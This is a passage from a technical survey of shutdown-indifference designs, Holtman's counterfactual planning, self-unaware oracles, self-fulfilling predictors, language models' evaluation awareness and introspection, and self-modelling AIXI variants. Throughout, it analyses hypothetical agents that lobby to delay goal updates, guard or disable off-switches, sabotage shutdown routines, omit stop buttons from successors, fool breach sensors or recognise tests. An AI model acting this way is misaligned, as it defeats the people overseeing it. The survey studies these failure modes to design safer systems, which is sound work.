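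*Causal indifference* avoids this. Carey and Everitt (2023) credit the method to Jessica Taylor in *Human Control*. The agent considers what would happen if something outside its control set the button to "pressed" or to "not pressed". The coin is equally likely to land tails in both cases, so the arm is useless.

This agent also prepares for shutdown. In the construction project, a routine that stops the machinery lowers utility by 1 in normal operation and prevents a loss of 100 after a press. If the agent gives the pressed case a weight of 25%, the weighted loss is 0.75 and the weighted benefit is 25, so it writes the routine. Carey and Everitt note that the agent still has no incentive to keep people properly informed. Arbital reports a suspicion that such an agent might misjudge the actual world, because it ignores real connections between the button and everything else. For example,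 a press often means that someone has noticed a fault.

### From a corrected reward to a second model

Koen Holtman first used a correction like Armstrong's for agents whose goals people can update. In *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), people upload a new reward function through a terminal, and a balancing term compensates the agent for the change. The agent plans as if its current reward function will never change, but follows the new one as soon as it arrives.

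Holtman tested this in a simulated car factory that runs for 25 steps. The agent can build ten cars in each step. A petrol car is worth 2 and an electric car is worth 1. After the sixth step, people upload a function under which each petrol car is worth −2. The agent can delay the upload by building nine petrol cars and spending the remaining resources on lobbying.

Suppose each step of lobbying adds one step of delay, and ignore discounting. An uncorrected agent that never lobbies earns 310, while one that lobbies in 19 steps earns 462 and never has to change its production. The corrected agent compares only the 20 it earns per step by making ten petrol cars with the 18 it earns by making nine and lobbying. In Holtman's simulations, the corrected agent never lobbied, however effective lobbying was.

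*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) gets the same behaviour without a balancing term by changing the world in which the agent plans. Holtman draws two diagrams for each agent.

The *learning world* represents the world the agent really acts in. Its diagram shows the successive states of the environment as a row of circles, with arrows from each state and action to the next state. Arrows also run to the actions from a growing record of everything observed so far, because the agent learns from it. For the stop-button agent, Holtman adds a row of modes, each either "go" or "stop", with arrows to the actions.

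The *planning world* is a model that the agent builds anew at every step. It starts from the current state, and a predictor learned from the record fills in the states that would follow. The diagram has squares for the actions to choose and diamonds for the rewards, but no row of modes. The predictor may predict that someone will press the button, but the agent in the planning world keeps acting after the press.

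If $o$ is the record, $s$ the current state, $m$ the mode and $\pi^*_p$ the best policy in the planning world, the definition of the agent is

$$\pi(o,s,m)=\begin{cases}\pi^*_p(s) & \text{if } m=\text{go}\\ \text{Null} & \text{if } m=\text{stop}\end{cases}$$

The Null action does nothing. The mode changes to "stop" when someone presses the button, when a fixed time limit passes, or when the total reward the agent expects in the planning world exceeds a set maximum. It never changes back. Holtman intends the maximum to catch an agent that is becoming too powerful for people to supervise.

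In the ten-step example, leaving the switch alone is worth 10 in the planning world and disabling it is worth 9, the same figures that the blind agent calculated. The agent also gains nothing from the arm that presses the button after tails. Under Armstrong's correction, the agent in effect plans as if no press will occur, so it gains by linking presses to bad news. In Holtman's planning world, presses can occur but don't stop the agent, so the coin still lands tails half the time and the agent still gets nothing when it does.

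### Why experience need not undo the indifference

Holtman's agent could go through the same interrupted runs as the blind agent and learn something different. After someone presses the off-switch, the agent's core (the hardware and software that select its actions) issues Null. The record then shows Null followed by an idle robot, so the predictor learns that Null leaves the robot idle. Langlois and Everitt's remedy for operator overrides works the same way, by recording the move actually carried out.

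This works only if the switch acts on the core. If it cuts power to the robot's motors instead, the record shows the command "lift" followed by no movement, and an accurate predictor will include this effect in the planning world. In that world, the agent still chooses actions after the switch is pressed, but none of them move anything, so it has a reason to guard the switch. Engineers who added a second, more direct switch for safety could therefore bring back the incentive the design was meant to remove.

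### Does anyone have to find the core inside the model?

Holtman presented the design to a wider audience in *Counterfactual Planning*, a series of forum posts from February 2021. One reader objected that an advanced agent's world model would be learned and opaque. To stop the agent from reasoning about shutdown, designers would have to find the part of the model that represents "I get turned off", and nobody knows how to do that reliably. Deleting that part might not be enough, because the agent might work the idea out again, or the model might contain four unconnected versions of it. Another objection was that designers could not pick out the agent's computing core inside a black-box model.

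In Holtman's design, programmers write the large-scale structure of the planning world by hand, including the rule that the planning policy chooses every action. Learning determines only how the environment responds to those actions. The learned part doesn't contain the link between pressing the off-switch and the end of the agent's choices, so nobody has to find and remove that link.

The learned part may still contain knowledge about the agent. Holtman observes that each entry in the record is a sample of the agent's behaviour, so a second learning system could use the record to predict what the agent will do. None of Holtman's agents uses such a self-model to build its planning world. The ordinary predictor may also learn facts about the agent's hardware, from direct observation or from design documents on the internet. This does not undermine the agent's indifference as long as the predictor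 treats the action as an input.

A bad predictor might contain a model of the core, work out what that core would do, and move the simulated robot accordingly, ignoring the action that the planner is trying out. Pressing the off-switch in the planning world would then stop the simulated core and the robot with it, so the agent would again have something to lose from being switched off.

A predictor that simulates the core instead of using the action can fit the record perfectly. If the core always turns right at a certain junction, both kinds of predictor will forecast a right turn every time. If the agent once turns left at random, the simulation will probably still predict a right turn, and the error will show that it ignores the action. Holtman therefore relies on random exploration, together with a preference for compact predictors, to favour those that respond to the action. This is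 a sound answer to the objection about locating the core, but it replaces an impractical search inside the model with a requirement on learning that engineers can test only partly. They cannot try every action in every situation, and some untried actions will be too dangerous to test.

### Whether the agent looks after its switch

An agent that is indifferent to whether its off-switch is pressed may still have a use for the material the switch is made of. Holtman describes an agent that makes paperclips and might use its control terminal for spare parts or scrap metal. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and keeping a steady supply of parts and scrap closer by, so that the agent always has an easier source. In the ten-step example, a free spare battery next to the agent would have the same effect.

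The agent has no reason to report a broken switch either. In the planning world, rewards are the same whether or not the switch works, so even a brief warning reduces the agent's total reward. Designers could reward such warnings, since the agent knows what the switch is and can tell whether it works. But they would have to specify what counts as a fault and make sure the agent did not cause faults in order to report them.

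Successors are a harder problem. If the agent builds a second machine as an assistant, it has no reason to give that machine a stop button, because the button would have no benefit in the planning world. The limit on expected reward might stop the agent before it finishes building a powerful assistant, but if the assistant is already running, the limit stops only the original agent. In 2021 Holtman described stopping such assistants in general as an unsolved problem. Carey and Everitt count a shutdown as complete only when every subordinate agent has stopped too. By that standard, Holtman's agent may fail to obey a press of the stop button even though its own core stops immediately.

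The agent can also have indirect reasons to seize the off-switch. The simulated people in the planning world resemble real people, so they expect the switch to work. An agent that considers threatening them to get more paperclips may predict that the threat will work better if the agent first blocks their way to the switch. Holtman hopes that human supervisors would reach the switch before the agent does, or that the limit on expected reward would stop the agent first, but accepts that both might fail.

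The planning world can create conflicts that would not occur in reality. Holtman describes simulations of the agent with the control terminal in which the people in the planning world find that their terminal has no effect and physically attack the agent. An agent that foresees such an attack could prepare for it in the real world.

### A press in the middle of a task

Someone can press the button while the agent is doing something dangerous to leave half finished. Suppose a crane has to move a load. The short route passes over a walkway and earns 10, and the route around the yard earns 9. There is a 5% chance that someone will press the button during the lift. If they do, the crane drops its load and earns nothing, and on the short route the drop also does damage worth 100.

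| Route | Value in the planning world | Expected value in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Over the walkway | 10 | 4.5 |
| Around the yard | 9 | 8.55 |

In the planning world, every lift finishes, so the agent sends the load over the walkway. A blind agent would do the same. An agent that accounted for the button press would go around the yard, but it would also have a reason to keep people away from the button.

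Holtman suggests replacing Null with a prepared shutdown routine, which for the crane might lower the load slowly. This deals with dangers that engineers have foreseen, but it is difficult to write such a routine for every case. Soares and colleagues ask whether an agent partway through constructing a building should let go of its machinery at once, which could endanger people nearby, or first take down what it has built, which could keep parts of the agent running for days.

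The agent may also sabotage the routine in advance. Holtman lists this as a known weakness of indifference methods: an agent may dismantle any equipment that its current goal does not require. If the crane needs its emergency brake only after the off-switch is pressed, the brake has no use in the planning world, so the agent may dismantle it.

Carey and Everitt define a *cautious* agent as one that people can always shut down without expecting to end up worse off than a neutral baseline. They introduce the condition because an obedient agent could still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. They prove that an agent benefits the human on average, or at least does no harm, if it is cautious, obeys shutdown requests, and ensures that the human makes such requests when necessary. Holtman's stop-button agent has no incentive to be cautious, because it ignores the outcome of a shutdown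 when it plans.

### Anvils in the planning world

Holtman's design brings back much of the anvil problem. Its planning world leaves out the core's role, so the agent plans as if it will keep choosing actions whatever happens to its switch or its processor.

Holtman considers an agent whose reward comes from a sensor that counts paperclips. The count arrives in the input registers, the part of the computing core that receives outside signals. An accurate predictor may include these registers, and the agent may notice that it could set them directly to a huge number. Holtman expects the agent to be "mostly indifferent to what happens to the atoms" between the input and output registers, so it might push the processor aside to reach the input registers.

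A falling anvil would crush the agent's input registers along with everything else. If the predictor is accurate and empty registers mean no reward, the agent will therefore keep the anvil away from its server. Delicate work inside the casing is more dangerous, because it appears to increase reward in the planning world but stops the agent in reality. An AIXI that has not yet learned where its percepts arrive could make either mistake. As Holtman's agent learns more about its hardware, it gets better at avoiding the anvil, but also at planning the delicate work that would stop it.

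Designers might try to correct this by making damage to the processor, but not a press of the off-switch, end the agent's choices in the planning world. They would then have to know which part of the learned model represents the processor, so the objection about locating the core would apply again. Holtman's reply to that objection works because the design treats every threat to the core the same way.

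Holtman instead protects the core with burglar-alarm sensors and a penalty. The agent's reward at each step is

$$\min(M,\ \text{paperclip count})-\beta B\cdot\text{breach}$$

Here $M$ is a generous estimate of how many paperclips the agent could honestly make in one step, $B$ is the discounted total of receiving $M$ at every step for ever, and the breach signal is 1 when something enters the protected zone and 0 otherwise. If $M$ is 5,000 and each step counts 99% as much as the one before, $B$ is 500,000. With $\beta$ set to 200, the penalty for a breach is 100 million. If a plan to tamper with the core has a 99% chance of escaping the sensors, it can gain at most 500,000 but carries an expected penalty of 1 million, so the agent rejects it.

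An AIXI with an impact sensor on its casing gets much the same protection, and in both cases an agent clever enough to fool the sensors escapes the penalty. Holtman proposes a decoy for such an agent. Designers place a button that gives a reward larger than $B$ in a separate zone, which carries a penalty larger than that reward but smaller than the penalty for approaching the core. An agent that finds an easy way past the sensors will go for this button first, and pressing it switches the agent off. The agent has no reason to disable the switch-off mechanism beforehand, because the mechanism has no effect in the planning world.

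If the learned model is a readable list of objects, designers can also edit the planning world directly. They could add a thick wall around the server in that world without building one in the laboratory, and the agent would expect a break-in to be too difficult. This false belief could also cause an accident, since the robot may expect no harm from stacking anvils beside the server.

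## Predictors with no concept of themselves

Holtman's agent may know where its processor is and what its off-switch does, because the design only keeps that knowledge out of its plans. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, went further in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019). He proposed an oracle, a system that only answers questions, with a detailed world model that doesn't represent the oracle itself.

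### How the oracle works

Engineers train the oracle by hiding parts of a huge body of data, perhaps the whole internet, and having it predict the hidden parts from the rest. Byrnes calls the oracle self-unaware if the world model it builds gives no special status to the oracle, its parts or its effects.

Suppose the oracle runs on a supercomputer in Mexico. It may learn from news stories that researchers are using this computer for an AI project, and it can predict how the project will go. But it can't conclude "that project is me", because nothing in its world model means "me". It could also predict that an anvil would destroy the computer, without recognizing that it runs on that computer.

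Because the oracle doesn't know that it has outputs, an ordinary program has to search the world model on the users' behalf. To find a cure for cancer, Byrnes would have this program print the most likely scenario in which someone discovers one in the next ten years. The scenario might describe a scientist who combines two therapies, and doctors could then test the combination.

The usual worry about oracles is that they might choose answers for their effect on the people who read them. To do this, an oracle has to know about its own outputs, for example that it has just written a 0 into a certain register. It also has to know what those outputs cause, for example that programmers will read the register and change their behaviour.

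Cleaning the data might remove the second kind of knowledge. A commenter who had worked for an advertising company doubted this was feasible. The company had scrubbed its records well enough to meet the European legal standard but could still narrow an anonymous customer down to about three people. Byrnes agreed that cleaning would be very hard and proposed removing the first kind of knowledge instead. Engineers would keep the program's records of its own operations separate from its world model, and he hoped they could prove that the two never mix.

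Byrnes counts an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent as self-aware because it has a special concept of its own actions. AIXI has one too, so it is self-aware by this definition, although it does not place the computation behind its actions anywhere in the world. The oracle may have a detailed model of the computer in Mexico, but it does not represent itself as acting. AIXI also compares its actions by their consequences, which the oracle never does with its answers.

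Once people publish the cure, an oracle that keeps reading the news will learn about a famous oracle in Mexico and model it from the outside, like any other machine. If people then ask for a cure for Alzheimer's disease, the most plausible scenario may be one in which scientists consult the oracle in Mexico. The answer would then depend on what the oracle predicts that machine will output. Byrnes would instead ask for a cure found by a group with no access to AI oracles. Like counterfactual planning, this question makes the system reason about a world that is deliberately different from the real one.

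An answer can also be dangerous without being manipulative. The scenario for curing cancer might involve a chemical that also starts a plague, and the printed description might omit the plague as a detail. Byrnes would guard against this by asking follow-up questions about side effects and rejecting scenarios with very low probabilities.

### Whether anyone could build it

One commenter accepted that a self-unaware oracle would probably be safe, but objected that "we have no idea how to do this". A system often predicts better if its world model includes its own effects on the world, so training for accurate prediction may lead it to include them. The commenter expected this to happen in two of Byrnes's three examples, a descendant of the 2019 language model GPT-2 and a system that imitates the human neocortex. Byrnes conceded that he was wrong about the third, Solomonoff induction, which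 is the ideal form of prediction behind AIXI's simplicity prior. It searches for the program that best predicts the data, and that program might have a concept of itself even though the search has none.

Byrnes replied that engineers understand the search well but can say little about the predictor it finds. He argued that they should therefore give the predictor no information about what it is doing, or even that it exists, so that it could not act on any harmful tendencies it had. This relies on engineers to keep the predictor ignorant, but it does not explain how to stop a capable predictor from inferring the information it was not given. Byrnes described the proposal as brainstorming and said he was still looking for a more rigorous version.

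Another commenter brought up the anvil problem, arguing that the line between the inside and outside of a system exists only in our models. For example, a learning program might stumble on operations that make its hardware emit radio waves. Byrnes answered that a self-unaware system could have such effects only by accident, and that the serious danger comes from systems that search for real-world effects with foresight. The commenter then imagined a program that seeks only to fill memory with zeros and progresses, through a series of accidents, from a security hole to deadly radiation, but admitted that this story needs a lot of luck.

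Selection among oracles is a less fanciful danger. If many groups run oracles, and some happen to give answers that keep their projects going, those oracles will stay in use longest. Before long, most of the oracles still running will tend to give such answers, though none of them has a concept of itself. Byrnes compared this to a camera company copying its most popular features, which worries nobody. But people who rely on a forecast often can't tell whether it is good, as camera buyers can by looking at a photograph.

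### Would a predictor recognise itself?

John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic (\$100 prize)*, argued that self-unawareness might need no special engineering. He pointed out that a learning algorithm looks for patterns in data about itself just as it does in any other data. People are not born knowing how their brains work, and a learning program likewise does not start out with a model of its own code. The Predict-O-Matic, an imaginary prediction machine from a story by Abram Demski, might learn that a machine of that name exists and model it like everything else. Maxwell suspected that only special code would give it what he called an "ego".

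Such a machine would sometimes have to predict its own predictions. A full simulation of itself would contain another full simulation, without end. Maxwell assumed that a practical version would use a cruder summary instead, such as a record of how its past predictions turned out. Real language models also have to estimate, because they cannot run themselves to see what they will say (*The Self-Execution Benchmark*, 2025).

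The commenter evhub thought that training would produce an ego without special code, because training favours simple models. A predictor with enough data about itself would store the same information twice, once in the machinery that makes its predictions and once in its description of that machinery. Using the machinery for both purposes would be simpler. Maxwell replied that a compression program is not especially good at compressing its own source code. evhub answered that in a system like GPT-2, training produces almost all the prediction machinery, so the pressure towards simplicity applies to the machinery as well.

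This is a good reason to expect shared machinery, but a predictor could share machinery without recognizing itself. Maxwell gave the example of someone who expects every stapler to work like the others without thinking they are all the same stapler. Similarly, if a thousand copies of the Predict-O-Matic were running in different offices, one of them could use its own machinery to predict all the others without knowing which one it was. Its forecasts of what "the Predict-O-Matic" will say could still match its own answers closely.

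### Forecasts that make themselves true

Some predictions come true because someone made them. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing this month while its customers are calm. If a published forecast puts the risk at 50% or more, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance rises to 99.9%. A published forecast of either 2% or 99.9% would then be correct. Maxwell argued that a predictor would not look for such self-fulfilling forecasts by default, because plain prediction doesn't include checking what would happen if the forecast were published. He offered \$100 to the first person who could explain clearly what might go wrong.

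Lukas Finnveden replied that it depends on the training. If engineers train the predictor on a fixed set of past cases and then freeze it, its forecasts can't change the data that determine its score. If they instead have it forecast future events and score it on what happens, training will favour self-fulfilling forecasts. A common scoring method measures how surprising the outcomes are, in bits. In the bank example, a correct forecast has an average surprise of about 0.14 bits if customers stay calm, but only about 0.01 if they panic, because the outcome is then almost certain. A training method that tried variations and kept the best scorers could therefore produce a predictor that causes the panic. Maxwell said this sounded more like reinforcement learning than the design he meant. Finnveden answered that people might set up such training believing it was ordinary prediction.

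Vanessa Kosoy described a predictor that makes its forecasts come true while assuming that they have no effect. In each round it forecasts A or B. After a forecast of A, A happens 99% of the time, and after a forecast of B, B always happens. The predictor assumes that B has some fixed probability, estimates it from past rounds, and forecasts B with that probability. If it forecasts B with frequency $f$, then B happens with frequency

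$$f' = f+0.01(1-f)$$

which is higher than $f$ until $f$ reaches 1. The estimate therefore drifts upwards, and in the limit the predictor always forecasts B.

Because the asymmetry is so small, the drift is extremely slow. After a million rounds, a predictor that started with every possible probability of B equally likely still forecasts A in 44% of cases on average. If A came true only half the time after a forecast of A, it would forecast A in less than 0.1% of cases by then. The effect therefore matters most where forecasts strongly influence events.

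The prize went to the commenter Bunthut for an example in which a false belief makes itself true. Suppose the Predict-O-Matic comes to believe that "the metal box on your desk" makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. The box is the Predict-O-Matic itself, but the Predict-O-Matic doesn't have to know this.

1. You ask how likely your digital records are to survive for 100 years.
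2. The answer depends on how much effort you put into protecting them, which depends on what the box tells you.
3. The Predict-O-Matic works out which forecasts would be self-fulfilling, and which of those would lead to the most paperclips. Less secure records mean more paper and more paperclips, so it expects the box to give the lowest one.
4. That forecast would be correct if the box gave it, so the Predict-O-Matic gives it as its own answer.

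The machine now behaves exactly as it believed the box would, though nobody gave it a goal involving paperclips.

In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, published a month later, Maxwell concluded that self-fulfilling forecasts don't require self-awareness. Suppose two predictors know everything about each other and nothing about themselves. If the first believes that the second is always right, it may keep revising its prediction of the future until the second's forecast matches what follows, which makes that forecast self-fulfilling. Maxwell wasn't certain that the revisions would always settle on an answer.

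Using a predictor repeatedly can have the same result. If someone publishes a mistaken forecast that the bank has a 60% chance of failing, a predictor that reads it in the news will correctly forecast 99.9%. Once people publish that number, the predictor will repeat it in every later forecast. It doesn't need to know that it made any of these forecasts.

Self-unawareness can therefore stop an oracle from planning to steer the world, but not from steering it by accident. Maxwell suggested asking what would happen if people ignored the predictor and any others like it. In the bank example, the answer is 2%. Users could then ask what would follow from a particular action. Bunthut had warned that the answer may depend on why people would take that action, and one reason could be another forecast. He suggested asking only about actions that the user would take immediately, before learning anything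 new. This does not help if many people are consulting predictors at once.

### What language models know about their situation

Maxwell guessed in 2019 that learning algorithms would stay unaware of themselves as they advanced. Language models, which learn to predict text before developers train them as assistants, soon gave reason to doubt this. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) describes a 2024 benchmark, the Situational Awareness Dataset, with more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives an example in which the prompt asks an AI to reply in German and anyone else to reply in English. Some models correctly replied in German. When researchers asked Claude 3 Opus to describe its situation, it inferred that it was in a study of AI self-awareness, which the prompt had not mentioned.

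More recent models also have self-knowledge that they could not have learned from general text about AI. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that Betley and colleagues trained models to make risky decisions or write insecure code, and that the models could then describe these tendencies without being trained to do so. The same paper reports that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of its alignment and often understood their exact purpose. Such recognition can affect behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked recognising a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts.

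Designers therefore cannot count on a language model happening to be ignorant of itself. Growing capability is only part of the reason, because developers also train assistants to describe themselves as AI systems and often repeat this in the prompt. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) cautions that much apparent self-knowledge may come from the prompt, or from combining it with general facts about language models. It proposes that a model without a memory of its own past experiences can have only very limited awareness of its situation. An assistant that knows it is a language model being tested may still not know which processor it runs on.

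### Whether models can observe their own processing

Byrnes's argument depends on whether facts about a system's own operations reach its world model. Researchers study this question as introspection, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results mixed. Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. It did better than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour, which suggests it had information the records did not contain. But when Song and colleagues asked models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, each model's judgments matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

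In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested introspection in language models. He identified the pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept, added it while the model was working on something else, and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual. In some trials, the model named the concept. When the added pattern stood for text in capital letters, the model reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept". Lindsey notes that this situation never arises in training or ordinary use.

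Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether such results show introspection. They re-examined a test in which models predict labels derived from their own internal states, and found that simple classifiers given only the input did just as well. In tests like Lindsey's, models could not reliably distinguish interference with their internal states from changes to their input text. They may therefore detect an anomaly without detecting that it is internal. If so, some imprecise information about a model's own processing still reaches its answers, and Byrnes's design would have to block even that.

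### Keeping a model ignorant on purpose

Leaving computers out of a model's training data is one way to keep it from learning about itself. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. Landymore's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports Duvenaud as saying that the talkie models were not yet smart enough to work out when their data ended. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained on Classical Chinese that explained "artificial intelligence" in terms of Buddhist wisdom and karma.

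Levine and colleagues found that this ignorance is hard to maintain. Their filter let through enough later text for talkie to know about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern software for transcribing scanned pages tended to insert modern facts into old books. They also used a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's replies during training, and after this stage a smaller version wrote in numbered lists like a website. Users can also introduce modern knowledge through prompts. After seeing a few Python programs in its prompt, talkie could write some very simple ones, although its data predated digital computers. An oracle trained this way would also lack the knowledge of modern medicine it would need to find a cure for cancer.

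A narrower filter removes only text about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), researchers used a blocklist to do this, which left 453.5 billion unique tokens for a 500-billion-token training run. The filtered model gave fewer misaligned answers than an unfiltered one, but the experiment didn't test whether the model knew what it was. Adding stories of AI systems behaving well reduced misaligned answers far more than filtering did, so developers who follow this finding will teach their models more about AI.

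These experiments restrict what a model knows about the world. Byrnes's oracle could know all about computers, including its own, as long as nothing linked this knowledge to its own outputs. It is still unknown whether engineers can build a learned system with that separation, and the separation would be hard to verify. *Latent Introspection* (2026) ran an experiment like Lindsey's on an open model with 32 billion parameters. When researchers asked the model whether anyone had inserted a concept, its most likely answer was always "no". After they added an explanation of how a model might access its earlier internal states, it detected 39.9% of insertions, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. The model already had information about the insertions when it answered "no", so a model's denial that it knows anything about itself is weak evidence that it lacks such knowledge.

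## Agents whose world models include themselves

Byrnes wanted a system that could not connect its knowledge of the world with itself. Other researchers have tried to give AIXI that connection by changing its definition so that its own actions and hardware can appear in its hypotheses. Each attempt raises the questions of whether the agent can represent the destruction of its hardware, whether it then avoids dropping an anvil on that hardware, and whether the same knowledge gives it a reason to guard against shutdown.

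### One distribution for actions and percepts

The most direct change is to have AIXI predict its own actions as it predicts its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter analysed such an agent, joint AIXI, in 2025. AIXI's usual hypotheses take actions as inputs, but joint AIXI's hypotheses generate the whole history, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, including the actions. A single hypothesis can describe a laboratory in which a chip heats up, the heat causes an odd action, and the action causes a percept.

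Actions now count as evidence. When joint AIXI considers action $a_t$ after history $h$, the weight of hypothesis $\nu_i$ is

$$w_i(h\,a_t)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(h\,a_t)}{\sum_j w_j\,\nu_j(h\,a_t)}$$

where $w_i$ is its prior weight. Hypotheses that made the action likely gain weight. Joint AIXI therefore judges an action partly by what the fact of taking it would reveal about the world, an approach that philosophers call evidential decision theory.

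Because AIXI is harder to compute than its hypotheses, nothing guarantees that any hypothesis predicts AIXI's actions well. Wyeth and Hutter therefore study the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They use an echo environment, where each percept repeats the action just taken. Ordinary AIXI learns this quickly. If the echo environment takes 10 bits to describe, AIXI's mixture gives the whole sequence of correct percepts a probability of at least 1/1,024, however long the sequence grows, so its errors have to die out. For joint AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter prove that some sequence of actions drives that probability to 0, though no program can compute such a sequence.

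They also prove that joint AIXI learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions, if it rescales its predictions at every step so that they sum to 1 (Solomonoff normalisation). Since rescaling fixes the failure on the echo, the unscaled agent's error must be that it keeps returning to a substantial probability that no percept will arrive, not that it predicts the wrong percept. If semimeasure loss means death, joint AIXI repeatedly assigns a substantial probability to dying in a world where nothing threatens it. However, rescaling also discards the probability with which AIXI could represent an end of its percepts.

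Neither theorem settles how joint AIXI would behave in practice. The agent picks its own actions and may never produce the adversary's sequence. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the positive result extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open.

Joint AIXI can represent the destruction of its hardware more fully than AIXI can. One of its hypotheses may be that, after an anvil crushes the server, the record contains only blank actions. But joint AIXI still plans as if it will take the best action at every later step, which causes problems because it also treats its actions as evidence.

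Suppose joint AIXI gives 99% to a hypothesis on which its chips produce its actions, and 1% to one on which the chips don't matter. Both predict the same image of a broken server just after the drop. As before, leaving the anvil alone is worth 9.7, and dropping it is worth 10 if the agent keeps control of the robot and 0 if it does not. The agent then considers a plan to lift a box after the drop. On the chip hypothesis, a crushed server has a 1 in 100,000 chance of sending that command. On the other hypothesis, the chance is 1/2. Updating on the planned lift lowers the weight of the chip hypothesis from 99% to 0.2%, so joint AIXI values the drop at 9.98 and drops the anvil. It has treated its own planned action as evidence that the anvil would do no harm. An ordinary AIXI that gave 99% to losing control of the robot would value the drop at 0.1, because its planned actions never change its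 weights.

### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

The echo problem arises because AIXI's actions come from outside its hypothesis class. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) removes this cause by closing the computability gap between the agent and its hypotheses.

A universal predictor must handle programs that run forever without producing output. It could do this with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether a program will ever finish. But a halting oracle handles only programs that do not use the oracle themselves, so the predictor could not be one of its own hypotheses. An oracle that also handled programs that use it would seem to lead to a paradox, because a program could use the oracle to predict its own output and then output the opposite.

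A reflective oracle escapes the paradox by sometimes answering at random. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) describes the oracle as answering whether the probability that a given program produces a given output is higher than $p$. It must answer yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly $p$. Suppose the contrary program asks the oracle whether it is more likely than not to output 1, then does the opposite. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the only case where the oracle may answer at random. A user can estimate a probability without running the program by asking about different values of $p$. Ten questions narrow it to a range of about 0.001.

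Reflective AIXI considers all environments that a program with access to this oracle can simulate. Its choices are no harder to compute than its hypotheses, so a hypothesis can contain another reflective AIXI. Fallenstein and colleagues give the example of a world that always produces whichever bit the predictor considers less likely. In that world, a reflective predictor learns to give each bit a probability of one half.

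The construction also solves a problem that arises when two agents try to predict each other. If the first agent's best policy is missing from the second agent's list of candidates, one can add it, but this may change the second agent's best policy, which may then be missing from the first agent's list, and so on. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use reflective oracles to build a class of policies that contains every computable policy and the best responses to beliefs about that class. With a suitable oracle, an ordinary program can approximate these policies more closely the longer it runs. Bensinger's complaint that two identical AIXIs could never fully understand each other does not apply to reflective AIXI.

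Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. They see its main weakness as its continued assumption of unlimited computation, which makes it unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself.

Reflective AIXI gains less on the anvil problem. It can model a machine as capable as itself and what an anvil does to it, but it still plans as if the same rule will make all its later choices. It also loses AIXI's way of representing an end of percepts. When a program may run forever, the oracle treats the missing probability as belonging to some of the possible outputs. If a program simulates the server's input wire and stops producing output when the anvil cuts it, the oracle still has to supply percepts, and its definition does not fix which ones. One reflective oracle might supply black images and no reward, and another the highest reward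 forever. Two reflective AIXIs could therefore make different predictions about the anvil just because they use different oracles. Programs that explicitly predict zeros after the crash avoid this problem, since the oracle leaves complete predictions unchanged.

### Planning with a prediction of oneself

Joint AIXI predicts its later actions but ignores the predictions when it plans. Self-AIXI, which Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023) defined in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, plans with them. It has one mixture, $\xi$, over environments and another, $\zeta$, over policies that it might itself be following. It learns about its policy from its own record of actions. Its rule is

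$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_{a}\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the reward it expects if it takes action $a$ now and $\zeta$ supplies every later action. The formula has one maximisation, for the present choice. Catt and colleagues wanted to explain why programs such as MuZero do well when they learn to predict the results of their own planning. In their experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI beat an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

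Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, illustrates the difference between the two ways of planning with a robot that cleans up after a nuclear disaster. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into these rooms, planning to behave properly each time. Suppose a clean job scores 10, a spill scores −20 and staying out scores 2, and the robot has had spills on four of its ten visits. AIXI still expects 10 from going in. A robot that predicts its own actions from its record expects $0.6\times10-0.4\times20=-2$, so it stays out. Off-policy AIXI, which Wyeth now calls hardened AIXI, has to recompute its past choices to learn that it misbehaves in these rooms, but a self-predicting agent learns this directly.

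Self-AIXI updates its beliefs about the environment only on percepts and its beliefs about its policy only on actions. It therefore can't use what it has learned about electronics from its camera to predict whether it could still choose actions after an anvil crushed its chip. Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI removes this division by combining joint AIXI's single distribution with a reflective oracle and Self-AIXI's one-step planning. One simulation of the laboratory can then predict both the robot's actions and what the camera shows.

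Wyeth observes that with reflective oracles, the probabilities that the two kinds of belief assign to any history differ by at most a constant factor. Enough evidence will override such a factor, but an agent can't gather that evidence by dropping the anvil on itself. A factor of 64 was enough to decide the robot's choice when that choice depended on whether its percepts would end.

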